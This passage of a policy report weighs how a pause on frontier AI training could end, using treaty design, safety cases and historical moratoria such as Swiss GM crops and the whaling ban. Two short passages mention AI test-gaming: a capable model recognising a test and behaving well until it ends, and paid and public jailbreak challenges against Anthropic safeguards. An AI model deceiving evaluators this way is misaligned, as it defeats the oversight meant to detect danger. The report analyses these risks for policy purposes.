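- a field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, with years of successful results;
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence;
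- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI.

They also suggest that leaders might require solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. They think the halt might need to last for decades, and that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still use sabotage or military force against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier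 treaties, but they want them because one country's departure could start a race.

### What earlier treaties offer

Finke looked for better models in treaties on weapons and the environment, several of which have had fixed terms. The 1991 START treaty limited American and Soviet nuclear arms for 15 years, with the option of five-year extensions. Its eventual successor, New START, had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended by five years only two days before it would have lapsed. The Washington Naval Treaty ran for about 14 years, and any one country could end it for everyone with two years' notice, as Japan did. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons initially had a 25-year term, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

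Other agreements have no end date but allow members to leave. These include the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice under the Paris Agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members don't accept the withdrawal as valid.

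None of these treaties includes a condition for ending it once it has succeeded, perhaps because their drafters wanted most of the restrictions to last. Nobody hopes to resume making biological weapons once it becomes safe, whereas many supporters of an AI pause do want development to resume. AI negotiators can therefore draw on many examples of how a country can leave a treaty, but few of how to recognise that a treaty is no longer needed.

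Finke proposes four ranked criteria for a good condition. First, it should be *accurate*, tracking the real danger even when people try to manipulate it. Second, it should *preserve sovereignty* by leaving each country a plausible way out. Third, it should be *verifiable*, so that everyone can tell when it has been met. Fourth, it should have a successful *precedent* in earlier agreements.

The grades below assume that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute. Meeting a condition raises the limit but does not necessarily end the agreement.

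| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No condition** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Fixed time limit** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
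| **Conditions written later** | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and some are open to dispute. Finke's discussion rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium. The high mark for verifying an absence of incidents looks generous, because people often disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused some harm. Opponents of resumption could even cause incidents on purpose. A clean record with today's models is also weak evidence that much stronger ones would be safe.

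Tying the end of the agreement to a global AI project has a different weakness, because a country whose membership was required could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, for example by resisting cyberattacks or supporting people who lose their jobs. It is the only condition that Finke grades as highly accurate. But someone has to decide how much preparedness is enough. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent giving up the decision. If governments could agree on a list of specific problems, they could instead ask the council whether researchers had solved them.

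### Setting the conditions later

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The restrictions would begin immediately and last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. These conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

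Finke's plan adapts the approach of the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose members promised to study damage to the ozone layer before they knew which limits to adopt. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, setting limits first and exit conditions later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

This gives negotiators time to learn, but it postpones the hardest argument until the fifth year. If they then agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, the agreement would apparently lapse. A country that wanted to resume development could therefore end the pause by refusing every proposal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council member that wanted the halt to continue could prolong it in the same way. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories could be enough, which would weaken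 each country's veto but make the choice of group contentious.

The five-year limit protects against an endless pause only until the signatories accept a condition for ending it. If nobody could meet that condition, the restrictions could continue indefinitely. A final expiry date that applied even after the signatories had agreed on conditions would prevent this, but it could end the restrictions while the danger remained.

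Any signatory could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining that a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips to catch up and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so with a longer notice period the outsider might catch up before the signatories could respond. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

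### How much proof is enough

Barnett feared that a pause would last for decades if companies had to prove their systems safe before resuming. The usual reply is that a regulator can ask for less than proof, such as a safety case. This is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is below a stated level. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Operators can meet the requirement without proving that no accident will happen.

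OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something similar for AI in November 2026. According to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*, they wrote that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing successive capability thresholds. How hard this would be depends on what counts as sufficient.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed system would cause a catastrophe. The developer runs a test that always passes safe systems and catches a share *d* of dangerous ones. If the system passes, the remaining risk is

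0.2(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8]

| Highest risk the law allows | Share of dangerous systems the test must catch |
|---|---|
| 12% | 45% |
| 6% | 74% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% |

With the 12% limit from earlier examples, a test that misses half of all dangerous systems would be good enough. The official who feared blame and accepted only 6% would need a considerably better test. If the law demanded certainty, the test would have to catch every dangerous system. Barnett's prediction is convincing if the law demands certainty, but much less so if it accepts a risk of several percent.

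Nobody knows *d* for a system more capable than any yet built. Researchers can train models with deliberate flaws and see how many their tests catch, but a future system may have different flaws. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until the test ended. If that lowered the share caught to 10%, the risk after a pass would be about 18%, only slightly below the 20% the regulator started with.

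Two tests that each catch 75% of dangerous systems would together catch about 94% if their failures were unrelated. But a system that can pass one behavioural test by deception may well pass the other the same way. Evidence from inside the model would be especially valuable because it might not fail in the same way.

### What safety researchers can show so far

The strictest approach is a mathematical proof. Finke describes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and then prove that they meet a safety requirement. Such proofs might rule out harmful output or limit its probability. However, many AI developers consider provably safe AI unachievable.

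Interpretability researchers have the less demanding aim of understanding what happens inside a model. Many try to break its computations down into "features", distinct concepts that contribute to its output. Finke suggests that a government could allow development to resume once researchers had built a sufficiently capable model whose outputs they could explain with a complete set of understandable features. But researchers haven't agreed on a precise test for this. Scher and colleagues also note that people can find and activate some features, but nobody can say with confidence why a model made a particular choice.

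Tests of safeguards against misuse are closer to practical use. In a 2025 study that Finke cites, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic paid testers to look for a way to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions. In about 3,000 hours of work, none found a method that worked on all ten, though they got harmful answers in many individual cases. When Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every test case within five days.

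Even without the second result, 3,000 hours of testing would support only a limited claim. If a failure never occurs in *n* hours of testing, we can be about 95% confident that it happens less than once every *n*/3 hours, or 1,000 hours in this case, provided later conditions resemble the test. If attackers spent 1,000 hours a day trying to break a widely used model, the result would be compatible with one complete success a day. A regulator could accept that rate for a model that gives mildly dangerous advice, but not for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

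Finke doesn't recommend any of these three as a ready-made condition for ending a pause and says that none would be enough on its own. The evidence partly supports both Barnett and his critics. Developers can already produce measurable evidence about particular dangers, so requiring a safety case need not block every system for decades. But researchers today seem a long way from being able to make a convincing case that a far more capable system would not escape human control.

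A jump in capability when development resumes would make safety harder to prove. A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. The first system built after a long pause might be too capable for that argument. Its developer would then have to show that safeguards would contain it or that it wouldn't try to cause harm, and much of the evidence would come from older, weaker models.

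Under a pause on training, a regulator deciding whether to permit a run also has to judge a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas a company can examine a finished model before releasing it. Scher and colleagues, who would rather limit capabilities than compute, say nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A regulator could reduce this problem by permitting a somewhat larger run and studying the result before allowing the next one.

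## How temporary pauses are extended

Lawmakers who want a pause to be temporary often add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. The pause's opponents then win if nobody acts. Yet Switzerland's five-year pause on growing genetically modified crops will have lasted at least 25 years, and the US Congress renewed one-year bans on offshore drilling for more than 25 years.

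### Who needs a majority

Members of the first US Congress argued about sunset clauses. James Madison wanted an end date for a new tax on imports, and Congress agreed to one. Some members had thought this unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax, but Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal, as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007).

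Gersen agrees with Gerry, but adds that an end date makes a law easier to defend until it expires. Opponents have little reason to repeal a law that will soon expire anyway. The political fight over a one-year AI pause would probably happen shortly before it expired. If the pause ran for ten years, both sides would at first behave as though it were permanent.

Congress doesn't follow a consistent pattern when temporary laws are due to expire. It kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ten-year ban on some assault weapons expire in 2004. Gersen found no comprehensive study of how often each outcome occurs.

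*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) argues that renewal depends less on the temporary law than on the permanent rule that would apply without it. If the president, the 60th senator and the median member of the House majority can't accept that rule, they have a reason to renew. Suppose an AI pause is about to lapse and no other law covers frontier training. A senator who wants regulated development might vote to extend the pause because development would otherwise be unregulated. Once Congress has passed safety rules, the same senator can let the pause end.

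A sunset clause might also make a pause easier to pass, but the evidence is weak. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws about drug overdoses or public health insurance, some of which had sunset clauses. The clauses didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but didn't make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. None of the laws concerned technology, and members of Congress may react differently from the public.

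### How renewals change expectations

A company deciding whether to keep its staff and equipment during a pause has to guess whether lawmakers will renew the pause. Gersen notes that people may adapt too little to a temporary law if adapting is costly and they expect the law to lapse. AI developers who expected a pause to end on time would adapt little, leaving a large compute overhang. If they expected several renewals, they would cut back, and fewer companies and researchers would have a direct interest in ending the pause.

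Past renewals give people some basis for a guess. Suppose an investor knows only how many times lawmakers have renewed a pause, and began by treating every possible renewal rate as equally likely. After *n* renewals and no lapse, the chance of another renewal is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After one renewal, this gives a 67% chance of another. After five, the number in Switzerland so far, the chance is 86%. After 26, roughly the number for the American drilling bans, it is 96%, but those bans lapsed at the next deadline. The formula explains why investors might give up on a technology after several renewals, but it leaves out everything else they could know, such as a change in prices or an approaching election.

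Renewals can also create new supporters because, as Underhill and Ayres point out, people who come to rely on a temporary law are likely to join the effort to renew it. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a public subsidy that lawmakers adopted to fix a local, temporary problem, but that grew in scope and size until it became extremely difficult to repeal.

*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can still influence behaviour after it expires, even where that behaviour never depended on enforcement. Some universities or companies might therefore avoid large training runs after a pause because they had come to regard them as wrong. In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses bring the benefits their supporters claim and thinks they harm the political process.

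The table shows what happened when five pauses reached a deadline. The cases are well known or recent, not a random sample, so they can't show how often pauses in general are extended.

| Pause | First imposed or agreed | If nobody acted at the deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genetically modified crops in Switzerland** | 2005 | It would lapse | Five extensions, the latest to the end of 2030 |
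| **Older nuclear reactors in Germany** | 2011 | It would lapse after three months | A new law closed the reactors for good |
| **Commercial whaling** | 1982 | It would continue | Still in force, though some countries hunt outside it |
| **Offshore drilling in the United States** | 1981 | It would lapse each year | Renewed until 2008, then lapsed |
| **Local data-centre pauses in the United States** | Mostly 2025–2026 | Many would lapse | Most still in force in April 2026 |

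### Swiss crops

In November 2005, 55.6% of Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Times Higher Education (2005) reported that environmental, consumer and farming groups had proposed the ban. According to the Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture*, supporters argued that the pause would give scientists time to develop knowledge they lacked. Field trials and the sale of genetically modified food and animal feed remained legal.

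In May 2008, more than two years before the pause was due to end, the government decided to seek an extension. Parliament added three years, and later extensions moved the end date to 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2030. In 2012, a national research programme reported that it had found no risks to health or the environment specific to genetically modified plants. Parliament kept the pause even though this finding largely answered the original question.

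By 2021, the debate had shifted to gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. Some members of the lower house wanted to exempt it, but the house refused and voted 144 to 27, with 19 abstentions, to extend the pause for four more years, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. The extended pause explicitly covered gene-edited plants (GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021)).

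Unfinished legislation led to the most recent extension. In September 2024, the government announced a special law on new breeding techniques and planned to send it to Parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024). Swissinfo reported that work on the law was not far enough along to prevent a legal vacuum when the pause expired. A parliamentary committee proposed a two-year extension to cover the gap, but the government asked for five.

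The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, with one abstention, and the upper house agreed with no votes against and two abstentions. In June 2025, Parliament set the new end date at 31 December 2030, which the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* page still lists.

In 2005 scientists needed more time, but twenty years later the government did. This fits Oh's argument, because many lawmakers might have accepted regulated gene editing but not an end to the pause without new rules. It also means a government can get a longer pause by working slowly. The business federation economiesuisse complained that the government had delayed the law and had then asked for a longer extension than the committee had proposed.

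Several groups had adapted to the pause by then. In 2024, an alliance that included organic farmers launched a popular initiative to keep genetically modified crops out after the pause ended (Genetic Literacy Project, *As Switzerland mulls ending its ban on crop biotechnology*, 2024). VLOG, a German association for food made without genetic engineering, had welcomed the 2021 extension as good news for its whole industry in *Switzerland extends moratorium*.

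But pressure to end the pause is growing. In the lower house, opponents of an extension cast 16% of the yes-or-no votes in 2021 and 22% in 2025. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved looser rules for gene-edited crops. In *New breeding methods* (2026), scienceindustries, an association of chemical and pharmaceutical companies, called for Switzerland to relax its own rules.

### German reactors

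Barnett uses Germany as his example of a short pause that became permanent. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month nuclear moratorium. The government ordered the country's seven oldest operating reactors to shut down while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth, already offline, stayed off. On 30 June, the lower house of parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors permanently and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

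But Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power. A 2002 law banned new plants and capped how much more electricity each existing plant could produce, which allowed the last of them to run until about 2022. In late 2010, Merkel's government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The moratorium suspended this extension a few months after it became law, and the law that followed the moratorium returned the final closures to roughly the original date.

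Germany's 2011 pause did not create the policy of leaving nuclear power. The Fukushima accident also led to both the pause and the new law, so the law coming after the pause doesn't show that the pause caused it. Merkel's party lost control of Baden-Württemberg in a state election on 27 March, which gave her another reason to change course.

The government said it had paused the reactors to check their safety. In May, its Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been, although some were vulnerable to an aircraft crash. A separate ethics commission recommended phasing out nuclear power within ten years. The government followed the ethics commission, and now justified keeping the reactors closed on the broader ground that the remaining risk of nuclear power was unacceptable.

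Three months was too short for businesses to adapt to the pause, but many had already adapted to the 2002 law. Renewable-energy companies and municipal utilities had invested expecting the plants to close. The large nuclear operators lost money and went to court. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

The pause may still have affected the eight reactors that closed first. The electricity supply held up without them, and a politician who wanted them back had to argue for restarting them. The order lapsed in June, several weeks before the new law took effect, but the operators left the reactors off. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

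Germany's case therefore suggests that a pause can become permanent quickly when a majority already wants to end the activity and has an earlier law to return to. It is a poor example of a pause that became permanent through repeated extension.

### Commercial whaling

In July 1982, member governments of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Many supporters argued that scientists knew too little about whale numbers to set safe quotas. The decision required the commission to assess the effects of the zero limits by 1990 and to consider other catch limits.

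The decision set a deadline for the review but no end date for the ban. Setting new catch limits requires a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the members voting for or against can keep commercial whaling illegal under the commission's rules.

The commission's scientists at least partly solved the scientific problem by developing a method for setting quotas cautiously when population estimates are uncertain. In 1993, the commission's members declined to adopt the method, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The members accepted it in principle the following year, but said that whaling could not resume until they had also agreed on an inspection system. Talks about that system broke down in 2006.

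By then, many governments had other reasons for keeping the whaling ban, including the suffering of harpooned whales and a belief that killing whales was wrong however many there were. More population surveys could not resolve those objections. Whale-watching had also become a substantial business that depended on living whales.

In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted by 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force, and the ban continued. In 2018, Japan's proposal to let commercial whaling resume lost by 41 votes to 27. It needed 51 of the 68 votes to pass.

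Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways round the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it and so was not bound by it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan hunted whales under an exemption for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters. A pause that continues by default can last for decades, but the members who most want to end it may leave as a result.

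### American offshore drilling

The American drilling bans had the opposite default. From the end of 1981, Congress forbade the Interior Department to spend money on leasing parts of the seabed off California to oil companies. Supporters feared spills like the one off Santa Barbara in 1969 and wanted to protect beaches and fishing grounds. Congress renewed some version of the ban every year, and over time it covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts.

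Each ban lasted only as long as the spending bill that contained it. Gersen notes that annual spending laws work much like temporary legislation but differ from most of it because Congress has to pass some spending bill to keep the government running. A member who disliked the ban therefore had to get it removed from the bill or vote against money for national parks and other popular programmes. This took away much of the advantage that a yearly expiry date would normally give opponents. An AI pause renewed in the same way could last for years without Congress voting on it separately.

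In the summer of 2008, oil rose above $140 a barrel and petrol cost more than $4 a gallon. In June, John McCain, the presumptive Republican presidential nominee, dropped his support for the ban on offshore drilling. In July, President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban that his father had introduced in 1990, leaving only the ban in the spending bill.

House Democrats tried to replace the offshore drilling ban with a permanent law that allowed drilling far from the coast. The House passed the bill by 236 votes to 189 in September, but the Senate did not. The White House had threatened to veto a spending bill that renewed the ban, and a veto could have shut down the government five weeks before an election. Democratic leaders left the ban out of the spending bill, and it lapsed on 30 September.

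The original reason for the ban still held, since a spill could do as much damage in 2008 as in 1981, but the ban's drawbacks had become much easier to see. Yet lifting it would have done little for drivers at the time. The government's Energy Information Administration had estimated in 2007 that opening the closed areas would have no significant effect on oil production or prices before 2030.

Coastal businesses and politicians had come to expect waters free of oil rigs, but drivers everywhere were paying more for petrol. A pause can end quickly when voters blame it for a cost they notice every week, even if it has organised supporters and has been renewed for decades.

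The end of the ban didn't lead to drilling along either coast. In March 2010, President Obama proposed opening part of the Atlantic, but he dropped the plan after the Deepwater Horizon explosion the next month caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Data-centre pauses since 2025

American towns, counties and states are now pausing data centre projects, which is close to a live test of how temporary pauses are extended. These pauses restrict the buildings that house AI chips rather than the training of dangerous models, and they are mainly a response to worries about electricity, water and noise. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a working paper written with the help of AI tools, found 222 enacted or proposed local and state pauses on energy and computing projects by April 2026. About 207 covered data centres. Governments had adopted 130 of the 222 in the first four months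 of 2026.

Other counts vary widely because their methods differ. A Bipartisan Policy Center report found 54 local pauses in July 2026, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities counted at least 76 local governments that had attempted a pause or permanent ban (Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026)). GatherGov, a company that tracks public meetings, counted 270 jurisdictions that adopted one between January and early September.

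Many of these pauses have end dates. Of the 348 legal texts that Bommarito examined, 27.6% set a fixed period, 12.4% set a calendar date, and 13.5% end the pause on a fixed date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. If these groups don't overlap, just over half of the texts have a built-in end. Several others continue until officials adopt permanent rules or vote to lift the pause. Where Bommarito could find a numerical duration, the median was 365 days.

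The *Moratorium Nation* (2026) database listed 148 pauses as in force in April, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50, about a quarter of those adopted, as replaced, expired or rescinded. Bommarito recorded 17 extensions among 98 pauses, and GatherGov later counted 25 jurisdictions that had extended one. Most of the pauses were too new to have expired, so these figures are weak evidence of how often local governments will eventually extend them.

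The cases that have already reached a deadline went in different directions:

- Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks, when it adopted a new zoning district.
- Social Circle, Georgia, extended a 90-day pause once, then replaced it with permanent permit rules in January 2026.
- Coweta County, Georgia, replaced a 180-day pause with a permanent data-centre ordinance.
- Douglas and Troup counties, also in Georgia, appear to have let 90-day pauses expire without new rules.
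- DeKalb County, Georgia, began with 100 days in July 2025 and extended the pause twice, to June 2026, while it worked on new zoning categories.

A permanent ordinance usually allows some data centres under conditions, so it differs from a permanent ban. In the spring of 2026, one tracker listed 50 active bans and four local governments that had made theirs permanent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes many of the pauses as transitional measures that officials drop once they have permanent standards. As in Switzerland, how long the pause lasts depends largely on how long it takes to write those standards.

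State laws and courts limit how long local governments can keep a pause in place, whereas the Swiss Parliament faces no such limit. California allows an initial pause of 45 days and a total of two years, and requires a written progress report ten days before the pause expires. North Carolina forbids an extension unless officials have taken all reasonable and feasible steps towards solving the problem. Bommarito also notes that the US Supreme Court suggested in 2002 that judges should look more closely at pauses of over a year. Congress could put a similar test in an AI pause, so that a regulator would have to show what it had done during the pause before seeking an extension.

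States have moved more slowly. In June 2026, the New York legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres, and 14 states had introduced bills to ban development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. New York's pause was in force by August, when Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that other governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow.

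Maine's legislature had passed a pause too, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project planned for a town where a mill had closed in 2023 (Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*). As with petrol prices in 2008, people could easily see the harm the pause would do.

Many of the pauses that local governments adopted in early 2026 will come up for renewal in early 2027. Those decisions will provide much better evidence than is available so far on how often local officials extend a pause, though most will concern zoning rules for buildings.

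### Did anyone expect a jump?

Fear of a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ended was not officials' main reason for extending it in any of these five cases. A pause in whaling makes a later, limited hunt safer for the whale population, because whales can breed in the meantime. The German reactors would have produced the same power after a restart as before. Offshore oil would have taken years to reach the market.

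Developers can buy land and prepare applications during a data-centre pause, so a local government may face a rush of proposals when it ends. But the government can review each proposal separately, and the buildings take months or years to complete.

The Swiss case comes closest. Plant breeders elsewhere developed gene editing while the pause was in force, so lifting it could have let in methods that hardly existed in 2005. Parliament responded by clarifying that the pause covered these methods. However, in 2025 it said it was extending the pause because the law was not finished. Farmers would also have taken several growing seasons to adopt new crops.

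The historical cases therefore don't test Barnett's claim that fear of a jump would lead officials to keep extending an AI pause. They show that pauses can last for decades without that fear, and adding it could make an extension more likely. But whoever resumed first could also expect larger and faster benefits from a jump, and in 2008 the hope of cheaper oil helped end a ban that Congress had renewed for more than 25 years.

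## How a pause becomes a ban in practice

A pause can become a ban without repeated votes to extend it. A law may let the pause end only after some other body has acted, as California's law on nuclear reactors does. Officials may withhold permits for years without forbidding anything, as the European Union did with genetically modified crops. Or a government may halt an activity while it studies the risks and then make the halt permanent, as New York did with hydraulic fracturing.

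### California's wait for a waste site

In June 1976, Californians voted two to one against Proposition 15, a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power, according to *Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). The legislature had passed a milder law to take effect if the measure failed. That law bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the commission finds that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level radioactive waste.

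Even that finding wouldn't end the moratorium at once. Either house of the legislature could reject the finding within 100 legislative days. If the commission then made it again, the legislature could still cancel it by passing a statute.

The utility Pacific Gas & Electric, which had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast, challenged the law. A trial court found that the restrictions made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California could not have stopped construction on safety grounds, because only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. But the justices accepted the state's economic argument that, without a disposal method, nobody could predict the cost of the waste, and reactors might have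 to shut down when their storage pools filled.

The lower court had observed that California was concerned with whether a disposal method existed, not whether it was adequate. The standard of proof is therefore low, since nobody has to convince the state that reactors or their waste are safe. Yet nobody has met it in fifty years, because the federal government hasn't provided a disposal site, and a company that wants to build a reactor in California can do nothing about that. The government was supposed to start collecting used fuel from power plants by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site. *AB 2647* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, recounts the technical, legal and managerial trouble the project then ran into. The country still has no permanent repository.

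Half a dozen attempts to get round the law have failed in the past twenty years, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supports the moratorium. Recent bills have taken several approaches:

- LegiScan's *CA AB65* gives the text of a bill from the 2023–24 session that would have repealed the waste condition outright.
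- A 2024 bill asked only for a study of small reactors, but stalled in committee.
- Another bill to change the moratorium died in January 2026 after a committee postponed its hearing (LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025)).
- In April 2026, a committee rejected an exemption for reactors of 20 megawatts or less (FastDemocracy's *AB 1757* (2026)).

Assemblymember Lisa Calderon's bill would originally have exempted any reactor with a federally licensed design from the moratorium, but she reduced it to a study days before its first hearing, according to Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). The Assembly gave the narrower bill final approval in August by 71 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The Energy Commission must report by January 2028 and recommend any changes to the moratorium, which stays in force meanwhile (GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026)).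 The report may not lead to repeal. A similar study in Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its own moratorium.

California's moratorium also made it harder to learn what the state was giving up by keeping it. In 2021, state agencies agreed that nuclear power counted as clean energy, but Calderon says they left it out of their models of a carbon-free electricity system because new plants were illegal. Her act expressly allows the agencies to study nuclear power.

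The arguments on both sides have changed since 1976. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers now worry much less about storing used fuel and more about meeting California's target of entirely clean electricity by 2045. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the waste, but they also cite the $32 billion cost of the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the Trump administration's weakening of federal safety oversight. Many of them would still want to keep the moratorium even if a waste repository opened.

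A government that set an impossible condition can replace it. New Jersey had a similar rule, which it later called an outdated standard that nobody could meet. In April 2026, it changed the law so that safe storage of nuclear waste is enough, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. Eight states, including California, still have moratoria.

### How the EU stopped approving crops

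In the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a new genetically modified crop in the European Union usually needed the support of a committee of national representatives. Approval required 62 of the committee's 87 votes, and no genetically modified plant had passed such a vote since March 1998, according to BioWorld.

In June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they wanted to suspend new authorisations of genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Their declaration, printed in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), called on the European Commission to propose full rules on labelling and tracing GMO ingredients. The Independent reported that eleven applications were waiting at the time. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two. Their combined 30 votes left at most 57 for approval. Austria and Belgium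 later joined them, which raised the blocking votes to 39.

The five governments could not have kept this up alone. If national ministers also failed to reach a decision within three months, the law required the Commission to adopt its own proposal. For years, the Commission avoided forcing a decision. Nobody had to pass a moratorium because national governments and the Commission both found it easier to leave applications undecided. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this as a political decision to stop approvals until the EU agreed on a stricter system.

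Governments added conditions for ending the EU moratorium on GMOs while it was in place. After the Commission offered more safeguards in 2000, the five governments insisted on rules about liability for environmental damage as well as labelling and tracing (BioWorld). By February 2003, ministers had agreed on the labelling and tracing rules, and health commissioner David Byrne wanted approvals to resume. Germany, France, Greece and others refused, according to Times Higher Education's *GMO opponents argue against lifting of EU moratorium* (2003). They had some reason to wait, since the new rules were not yet law.

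In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The EU told the WTO's panel that no moratorium existed. In September 2006, the panel found that a general de facto moratorium had been in place from June 1999 until August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel (University of Reading, *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006*). The EU's violation was "undue delay" in deciding on applications. The panel also found that six countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved did not rest on proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

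By then, approvals had been under way for more than two years. In April 2004, ministers failed to agree on whether to approve a type of genetically modified sweetcorn, and this time the Commission approved it in May. Lab Online's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* describes the moratorium as having ended "by a legal default". The Commission had held the power to end it throughout, so what changed was its willingness to use that power, with new labelling rules in force and a trade dispute under way.

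Most of the approvals that followed were for importing food and animal feed, not for growing crops. In June 2005, 22 of the EU's 25 governments voted to let five countries keep their bans on approved varieties. The EU approved a modified potato for cultivation in 2010, but its maker, BASF, withdrew it two years later and moved its plant-biotechnology headquarters to the United States. In 2013, Monsanto gave up most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe. In 2015, the EU allowed each country to forbid cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and 17 countries did so across their whole territory. An insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 is still the only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially.

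The trade ruling was about delay, so governments could comply by deciding applications and then finding lawful reasons to prevent planting. A court that ordered an AI regulator to stop delaying might get the same result.

### American reactors since 1990

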